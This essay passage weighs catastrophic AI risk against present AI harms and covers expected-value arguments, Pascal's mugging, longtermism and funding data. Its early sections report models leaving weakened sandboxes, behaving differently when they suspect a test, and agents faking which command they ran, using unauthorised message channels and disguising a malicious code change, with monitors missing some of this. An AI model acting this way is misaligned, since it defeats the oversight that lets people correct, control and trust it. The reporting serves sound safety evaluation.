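Anthropic has also measured models' tendency to go out of bounds. Its testers put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39 percent of the scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security.

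The sandbox is deliberately weak, so the test measures whether a model will leave when leaving is easy, not whether it could break out of a strong one. The fall from 39 percent to about 3 percent suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour from one model to the next. The gap between 3.3 and 3.1 percent could easily be chance, even with 10,000 scenarios for each model. A rate of 3.1 percent still matters for a product that people use on a huge scale, since 10,000 runs under the same conditions would produce about 310 cases.

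The figures are also reliable only if a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Suppose a model goes out of bounds in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 12 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises four tests out of five, the testers will measure 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2 percent. Its rate in ordinary use, where it has little reason to suspect a test, could be close to 12 percent.

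Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how closely Mythos 5.2 resembles this imaginary model. In a separate set of behavioural audits, the company's investigators looked inside the models for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of the records for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. These figures come from Anthropic's documentation, quoted by cheema (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, but it might also take more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

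A falling score can also mislead if a developer keeps adjusting the model until the score looks good, because the score then becomes a substitute goal. The model may learn to stay inside sandboxes that resemble the test but leave others.

### Where the comparison stops

Most faults in poorly designed systems do not change when people test for them. The sepsis model calculates a patient's score the same way whether or not a researcher is checking it, so a hospital's trial on its own old records shows roughly how the model will do on new patients. A Waymo car drives past traffic cones just as carefully with or without an inspector on board. More testing of such systems under realistic conditions nearly always teaches people more about them.

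A system that notices tests or hides its aims can pass the same checks and still be dangerous. The ExploitGym agents were a mild case, since they wrote their plans where OpenAI's monitors could have read them. But they also developed a way to appear to have run one command when they had run another, and they used it in about 7 percent of the records METR examined. The uses METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

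The investigators' method had the same weakness. They had only a few days to read more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself carried out about 5 percent of the activity in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol failed to make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have detected them, a difficulty that inspectors of ordinary machines don't have with their measuring instruments.

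The comparison also fails in the other direction, because many ordinary harms don't come from any objective in the software. Robodebt's program did the calculation that officials had chosen, and a far more intelligent program following the same instruction would have issued the same false debts. The causes were an unlawful policy and a government that continued it after tribunals had rejected it, so research on giving AI systems the right aims would not have helped the students who received those debts.

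Institutions also failed at OpenAI. In late May, a team there saw an agent use an unauthorised message channel. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to agents exchanging messages through the shared storage service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to such an alarm and who can stop a run. The people responding to one of the most severe alarms now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

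## How much priority a low probability leaves

OpenAI's new rule about alarms would help with both a broken test and a dangerous model. Many measures help against only one of the two dangers, so a committee has to decide which deserves more of its time. It cannot decide this from probabilities alone, because the severity of each danger also matters. People insure their houses against fire, though a fire is unlikely, because the damage would be severe, and they take no precautions against some very likely harms because those harms are minor.

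### The value of extra effort

To compare two uses of the same effort, one can estimate how much harm each would prevent on average for what it costs:

value of extra effort per unit of cost = (probability × loss × fraction of the risk removed) ÷ cost

Suppose a village has a 2 percent chance of a flood that would drown 50 people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1 life. A wall that removes half the risk would save half a life on average. If the wall costs $1 million, the village pays $2 million for each life saved.

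Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, usually break this calculation into importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Importance* is the expected loss, which in the village is one life. *Tractability* is the share of a problem that is solved when total effort on it grows by a given percentage. *Neglectedness* is higher when people already spend less on the problem, because the same sum is then a larger percentage increase. Multiplying tractability by neglectedness gives the fraction of the risk that each extra dollar removes.

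For example, suppose that landslides and floods kill the same number of people in a country, and that a 10 percent increase in spending on either removes 1 percent of the risk. If the country spends $10 million a year on landslides, an extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase and removes 1 percent of the landslide risk. If it spends $1 billion on floods, the same $1 million is a 0.1 percent increase and removes about 0.01 percent of the flood risk. But a neglected problem isn't always a good choice. Hardly anybody works on preventing volcanic eruptions, for example, because nobody knows how to do it.

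### Breaking even with an improbable catastrophe

Suppose a committee could save 1,000 lives by spending a year on ordinary faults, such as alarms that hospitals switch on without a trial. It could instead spend the year trying to prevent a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 80 million lives, so the committee would save 1,000 lives on average if it reduced the risk by one part in 80,000, from 1 percent to 0.9999875 percent.

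| Credence in the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 1 part in 800,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 part in 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 part in 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 part in 800 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 part in 8 |

Lowering the credence from 1 to 0.01 percent makes work on catastrophe a hundred times harder to justify, but doesn't rule it out. The fraction of the risk that the work would remove matters just as much as the credence. A sceptic with a credence of 0.01 percent who thinks a year's work would remove a hundredth of the risk expects to save 8,000 lives. The sceptic therefore has a better reason to do the work than a worried colleague with a credence of 1 percent, who thinks it would remove only a millionth of the risk and so expects to save 80.

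The fraction is also harder to estimate. A hospital can count how many sepsis cases its alarm catches before and after a repair, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts in the Delphi study thought that precautions would roughly halve the risk of a much smaller catastrophe, but that estimate covers everything companies and governments might do. If a year of one committee's work contributes a thousandth of that reduction, it removes about one part in 2,000 of the risk, which is more than enough at a credence of 1 percent and too little at 0.01 percent. If it contributes only a millionth, it is too little at either credence. There is very little evidence about which contribution is closer to the truth.

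The fraction can even be negative. If a committee publishes a weak test for dangerous aims, and companies treat a pass as permission to release a model, the committee has made a catastrophe more likely.

The formula concerns *extra* effort, so its answer changes as the work proceeds. The committee's first meeting on ordinary faults might lead to trials in every hospital and save 500 lives. The tenth might improve the wording of a warning label and save five. If a meeting on loss of control would save 50 lives on average, the committee would do better to start with ordinary faults and switch to loss of control by the tenth meeting.

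### Counting only people alive today

Writers on catastrophic risk often appeal to *longtermism*, the view that making the distant future go well should be a high priority because so many people could live in it. Many people don't share that view. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations.

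They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. It puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Agencies estimate that price from what people pay for things like bike helmets and from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death, which is the lowest value of a life that the US Department of Transportation uses.

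Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to put the risk at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. They propose a package of measures for the next ten years, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

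The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so if such a catastrophe happens, each American's chance of dying is at least five in nine. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million each, that is worth $1.27 trillion. The government pays now and the benefit comes later, so Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefit exceeds the cost even if only American lives are counted.

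Most of these assumptions are cautious, and with the values that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. But the calculation depends on their judgment that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

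Shulman and Thornley have firmer evidence for pandemics than for AI, because pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have come roughly once a century, while AI has no such record. They calculate that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing those pandemics alone. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. By their figures, $10 billion pays for itself, counting only living Americans, if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing 5 billion people within the decade would need to believe that the money removes 1/500 of that risk. At 0.01 percent, the money would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, which is a lot to expect of any research programme.

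Passing a cost-benefit test also shows only that a measure is worthwhile. A committee with ten meetings and thirty worthwhile proposals still has to rank the proposals.

### The mugger's offer

Multiplying probabilities by losses leads to strange decisions when the probabilities are minute and the stakes are vast. The standard example is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue about a problem that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic powers to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do it. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the offer is worth 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days on average. He can't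 find a flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger chooses the size of the reward, so if Pascal had been a hundred times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a hundred times as many days. A person who always acts on probability multiplied by value, and who sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, will give in to anyone who makes a large enough promise.

Concern about AI involves much larger probabilities than Pascal's, though some people think it works the same way. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* reports that people dismiss a risk of one in a thousand, or a bit under 1 percent, because working on it would mean falling for this kind of argument. At Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion, a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people has an expected loss of less than a millionth of one life. The number of people alive is fixed,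 so it can't be raised to make up for such a small probability. At 1 percent, the expected loss is 80 million lives. People ordinarily take probabilities of that size seriously, and would not fly with an airline if one in a hundred of its flights crashed.

The problem returns if future people count and there could be enough of them. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk and has him ask only for a pint of beer. Suppose 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, and buying a stranger a pint has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing human extinction. The pint then saves ten lives on average, and it is hard to prove that the chance is smaller.

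### Probabilities small enough to ignore

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise they will almost certainly ruin themselves for prizes they never win. His threshold is one in 2 quadrillion, according to the philosopher Petra Kosonen in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, though he thinks other people may reasonably choose a different one. Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion is a fifth of that, so Monton would ignore the mugger and keep the wallet.

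Older proposals set a much higher threshold for ignoring a probability. Kosonen mentions the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, who set it at one in 10,000. That was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which sensible people don't worry about. Condorcet used similar reasoning to choose one in 144,768. The forum post suggests one in a million. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, doesn't name a figure but has no doubt that the threshold is below one in 100.

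A credence of 1 percent is above all of these thresholds, at 100 times Buffon's and 20 trillion times Monton's. A credence of 0.01 percent only just reaches Buffon's. People do sometimes ignore a 1 percent chance. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. He calls this clearly foolish and considers 1 percent "not so low".

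A careful sceptic will look instead at the chance that the committee's own work makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. In the break-even example, that chance is 1 percent × 1/80,000, or one in 8 million. At a credence of 0.01 percent, it is 0.01 percent × 1/800, which is also one in 8 million. That chance rounds down to zero under the thresholds proposed by Buffon, Condorcet and the forum post, but not under Monton's.

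Kosonen regards this as the strongest argument from small probabilities, but she thinks it fails when many people face the same choice. For example, an asteroid might be heading for Earth, with many defence stations that each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every crew decides its own chance is too small to bother with, the asteroid will almost certainly strike, even though the crews together would probably have stopped it.

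Seat belts raise the same difficulty. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of dying at about one in a million for every 500 miles of driving, and at about one in 100 over a lifetime. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million would never wear a belt on short trips, and so would take most of the lifetime risk. The essay therefore proposes adding up repeated or joint actions before applying a threshold. Even on conservative estimates, spending $1 billion on AI safety might lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. The essay treats that reduction as too large to ignore, though it falls below Buffon's threshold.

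A reader commenting on the essay identifies a weakness in the comparison. A driver controls all her later journeys, so her reasoning today affects whether she wears a seat belt next year. One donor has far less influence over other donors. A standards committee is somewhere in between, because many developers may follow a single requirement.

Whether a possibility falls below a threshold also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Pruss imagines a game in which a player wins a whole number of dollars drawn at random from −1 up to an enormous maximum. The game is worth playing, since only one result loses money. But if the maximum is large enough, every result is less probable than the threshold, and a player who ignores them all has nothing left to evaluate. Similarly, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe spread evenly over a century comes to about one in 88 million for each hour,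 but that small hourly risk is no reason to ignore the risk over the century. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore everything below a threshold stop caring whether they take a small risk or a much smaller one.

One repair, *tail discounting*, is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. Dividing an outcome into hours doesn't change its place in the ranking. Kosonen points out that human extinction would probably not be at either end, since futures full of suffering would be worse and flourishing ones better. The rule would therefore not let anyone ignore extinction. But it has a serious flaw, which is that a trader can offer its followers a series of deals that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free.

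### Reckless or timid

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that common sense gives conflicting advice about small probabilities, even though thresholds seem like common sense. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², which seems good for the same reason. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person predictably dies soon afterwards.

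Each trade seemed sensible, but together they lead to disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unpleasant features. A *reckless* ranking can place a tiny chance of something huge above a certain good. With a *timid* ranking, there is a point at which no gain, however large, makes up for even a slightly lower probability. With a *non-transitive* ranking, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

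*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that a person can add up the small losses of probability and stop trading when the ticket reaches the threshold. This limits the damage less than it seems to. Somebody who used Monton's threshold and accepted every earlier trade would make about 35,200 trades and end with a ticket that has a one in 2 quadrillion chance of working. Buffon's threshold would end the trading after about 9,200 trades, at one chance in 10,000. Both people would still almost certainly die that day. A threshold keeps people from accepting absurdly small probabilities, but it doesn't determine how much certainty they should give up before they reach it.

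Wilkinson defends the reckless option, which he calls *fanaticism*. His example is a donor who can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but thinks the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that each additional good life adds less value than the one before, so that the total can never pass a certain limit. How much good a gamble does then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so the donor would have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between the nets and the research.

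Wilkinson also answers Monton's argument that people live only once and so can't repeat a long-odds gamble until it succeeds. He thinks the argument has some force when only the gambler's own life is at stake. But he replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if they all take good gambles, some will succeed. This reply works best when the gambles are independent. If a thousand people pay the same mugger and he is lying, they all lose. Similarly, a thousand people working on AI safety are all working on the same few companies and technologies, and if those technologies would have been safe anyway, nearly all of that work was unnecessary.

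Philosophers have not agreed on how to resolve the paradox. People who put the risk from AI at 1 percent and count only the living don't need a solution, because their probability and stakes are both far from the range where the paradox arises.

### Estimates with little behind them

A small probability can be well supported. Actuaries, for example, know quite accurately the chance that a 56-year-old man dies today. The figure in Pascal's mugging is suspicious partly because Pascal has no evidence for one in 10 quadrillion rather than one in 10 quintillion. A 1 percent credence in an AI catastrophe is much larger than Pascal's, but it also rests mostly on judgment, and ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't fix that.

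Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome, so rounding that probability down to zero is sometimes reasonable. Similarly, a kitchen scale that measures to the nearest gram shows 0 for a grain of salt. The argument is weaker at 1 percent, because rounding 1 percent down to zero requires some evidence that the true figure is much lower, and not knowing whether it is 0.5 or 5 percent doesn't provide that evidence.

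Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more flexible treatment in August 2011, in a post called *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He would combine an estimate with a *prior*, which is what a person would expect before seeing the estimate. If both follow a bell curve, the combination is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

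weight = (prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (error of the estimate)²]

Suppose a funder has scored hundreds of safety projects on how much better or worse each did than usual. The scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the projects lie between −1 and 1. A new project has an estimated score of 100, with a standard error of 10. The estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 10²) = 1/101, so the adjusted score is 100/101, or about 1.

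That makes sense, even if it seems harsh, because an estimate that wrong is much more likely than a project that good, though both are extremely unlikely. For an average project to get an estimate of 100, the estimate must be off by ten times its usual error, while a project that truly scores 100 would be a hundred standard deviations away from everything the funder has seen.

Now suppose a hospital has tested another project on real patients, and its estimate is only 2 but has an error of just 0.1. Its adjusted estimate is about 1.98, so it ranks above the project that looked fifty times better. This is a strong argument for working on documented faults first, even for people who think a catastrophe is possible.

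The adjustment also means that the mugger can't always gain by promising more. If he promises ten times as much and the uncertainty about his promise also grows tenfold, the estimate becomes 1,000 with an error of 100. The adjusted figure is then about 0.1, so the larger promise is worth less than the original one.

The result depends heavily on the prior, though. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a score of 100 practically impossible, but some real projects are exceptional. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, did far more good than a typical health programme. A funder who allowed for a few projects like that would shrink the estimate much less. Nobody has yet had to prevent a loss of control over AI, so it is also unclear which past projects resemble an attempt to do so.

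Shrinking an estimate toward the average of other informed people's estimates can raise it as well as lower it. Suppose a sceptic's own reasoning gives a credence of 0.01 percent, while the informed people he has consulted average 2 percent. If he considers the two figures equally reliable, he should weight them equally, which gives about 1 percent. Winfield's judgement of "fantasy" should be adjusted in the same way.

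### The arithmetic of future lives

The stakes are much larger if future people count. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded from a figure of this size that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. With stakes this large, almost any work on preventing catastrophe would take priority over almost any work on ordinary faults. Thorstad begins his criticism in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* with Bostrom's calculation.

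*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) identifies three errors that inflate such figures. One is confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period. Those 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives for a billion years, which is 10 million centuries. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for the chance of lasting that long to reach even one millionth of a percentage point. A change that looks trivial over the whole future would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk in every century.

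People also forget the risk from everything that could go wrong later. If the risk is 10 percent in every century, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last about 10 centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk is worth 10 percent of those 10 centuries, or one century. At 1 percent per century, survivors can expect about 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth 1 percent of 100, again one century. On this simple model, a higher estimate of the risk per century does not make removing this century's risk more valuable. Saving one century of human life is still a very large benefit, but far smaller than Bostrom's figure.

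Thorstad's remaining objection is that the calculations ignore population dynamics. They assume that people will fill whatever space is available, but birth rates might stay low. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, a population of 8 billion would fall below 1 billion within ten generations.

"Mistakes" is a strong word for some of this, because no one knows how risk and population will develop, and Thorstad's critics can make different assumptions. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) rejects his conclusion and starts from the possibility of a vast future, with as many as 10⁵² people on one estimate. Critics can also answer the point about background risk by arguing that this century may be unusually dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk later falls to one in a million per century and stays there. Survivors could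 then expect at least 10,000 centuries on average, and removing a 1 percent risk this century would be worth about 100 centuries instead of one.

Nearly all of that value comes from the 1 percent chance of a very long and safe future. One percent is not a tiny probability in Monton's sense, but shrinkage should reduce this figure because it is poorly supported. Nobody has evidence about the risk of extinction thousands of centuries from now.

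Most of this dispute doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation. They use the risk over ten years, and most of the benefit they count goes to people who are already alive, so their result hardly depends on whether humanity lasts another thousand centuries or how many children people have. To reject their conclusion about AI, a sceptic has to argue that the risk over the next ten years is very low, or that the proposed work would remove almost none of it. Thorstad's objections to the theory of power-seeking weaken one argument that the risk is high, but they don't show that it is very low.

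## Whether attention to one danger is taken from the other

Many critics make the *distraction claim*, which is that attention to catastrophic AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Bundy published an early version of it in 2017. The claim can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about biased lending programs, that money and researchers go to speculative dangers instead of documented ones, or that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to shape policy in their favour. Evidence for one of these three isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a company could win over lawmakers by talking about catastrophe even if newspaper readers stayed just as worried about bias.

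### The claim in autumn 2026

The claim that one danger takes attention from the other became common in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender argued that research and policy should focus on avoiding uses of the technology that hurt people. The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument.

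Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whether or not the executives who called for a slowdown were sincere, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and people were pushing to ban AI from classrooms. She added that the people who profit from the AI boom will probably profit from spending on AI safety too.

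A simpler explanation for the timing is that the executives spoke four days after Coxon's resignation made the subject front-page news. Lennard's own example also counts somewhat against the distraction claim. Opposition to data centres grew during three years of frequent extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have pushed the issue entirely out of view.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day, Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. He drew on science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that claims about extinction can work as a smokescreen even if nobody intends them to. Ball wanted urgent laws against dangers such as fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright breaches and fake videos in elections.

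He was also concerned about blame. News reports described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. A story about a rogue machine leaves out the people who made those mistakes. In his October article, Ball added that the industry presents technical progress as practically a law of nature. People who believe that are less likely to ask why a company chose to build something.

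Ball is right about many of the headlines, but people who worry about loss of control also did much to establish what OpenAI had done wrong. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented the impossible tasks, and their findings give a regulator better grounds for blaming the company than a story about a rogue machine would.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the June one 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

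Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

Participants then rated several outcomes. They judged how capable AI is of causing each one, how likely it is within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines on the average rating:

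| What participants rated | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, from 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks, from 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

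The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, concern about those risks should have fallen, but only one of the figures is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look like real effects by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the only clear change in concern about immediate risks was the increase of 0.18 in February.

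The drop of 0.42 in May narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the correction, so it was worth checking. The June experiment had a larger sample and found a small rise. Based on its reported p-value, effects between roughly −0.2 and +0.4 would fit the data reasonably well, and that range excludes a drop as large as May's. But the June participants were all American, so the experiment would have missed the effect if the headlines had distracted only British readers.

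Participants in June also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care much less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because an agency has to divide its budget between the two dangers, while a participant can rate both as serious. Participants also read only a few headlines, which the researchers chose. Suppose a newspaper has room for one AI story on its front page, and the editor picks Hubinger's 10 percent estimate over a report on false welfare debts. Its readers may care about false debts as much as before, but they won't learn about the ones in that report.

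*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes similarly said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

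### Where the money goes

The extinction warnings of spring 2023 were an early test of whether money would move away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

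Public interest in the people who work on those harms also held up. Google searches for most prominent critics and organisations in AI ethics stayed about as common after the warnings or became more common, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster. Copyright was a possible exception because, after allowing for general interest in AI, searches about it tended to be slightly lower when searches about existential risk were higher. This is all weak evidence, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to almost everything connected with AI at the time.

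The sums are now much larger and much less equal. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder of work on AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected grants for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of those figures are guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

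The nearest equivalent for present-day concerns is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. It promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The coalition's first round of grants totaled $18 million, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about 70 percent of what the coalition promised over five years.

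These totals exaggerate the imbalance because they leave out most of what governments, universities and courts spend on present harms. Neither total would include the Robodebt inquiry or the Swedish screening trial, for instance. Some AI safety money also pays for work on present harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, counts AI's effects on young people among its priorities.

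A large imbalance in funding doesn't show that one side took the other's money, because that depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Coefficient Giving also pays for global health and farm animal welfare, and it is increasing its spending on both. If its donors lost interest in AI safety, they would probably buy more malaria nets before they paid for audits of lending programs. Ford and MacArthur, which fund work on biased AI, increased their commitments while spending on AI safety was growing. They might have increased them more if nobody had talked about extinction, but the figures contain no evidence of that.

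The funding imbalance could still affect standards. Volunteers and company employees write much of the text, and attending meetings costs money. A well-funded safety institute can afford to send somebody to every meeting, while a small group that represents welfare claimants may manage one a year. The committee would then hear far more about loss of control, even though nobody had taken money from the welfare group.

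### Two groups of researchers

Researchers are harder to move than money because they take years to train. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that AI safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. That count defines safety broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the field's main themes, so the 2 percent covers much of the work on both dangers. Either field could therefore grow a great deal by drawing people from the other 98 percent.

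*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the share of accepted papers about safety at three leading machine learning conferences grew more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. Dedicated safety organisations and funders were involved in only 150 of the 954 safety papers in 2026, so most of the growth came from outside that community. In a broader count in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. That count includes both fairness and safety, so work on fairness could have stood still while the total rose.

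Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that contained a keyword but were about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. The two fields were about the same size, although this partly reflects the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve specialise in ethics.

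Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent were between authors of the same type, safety or ethics. They could connect 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

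The division is real, but the 83.1 percent figure overstates it, since about half of these authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when field labels were assigned at random, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than from a division between safety and ethics.

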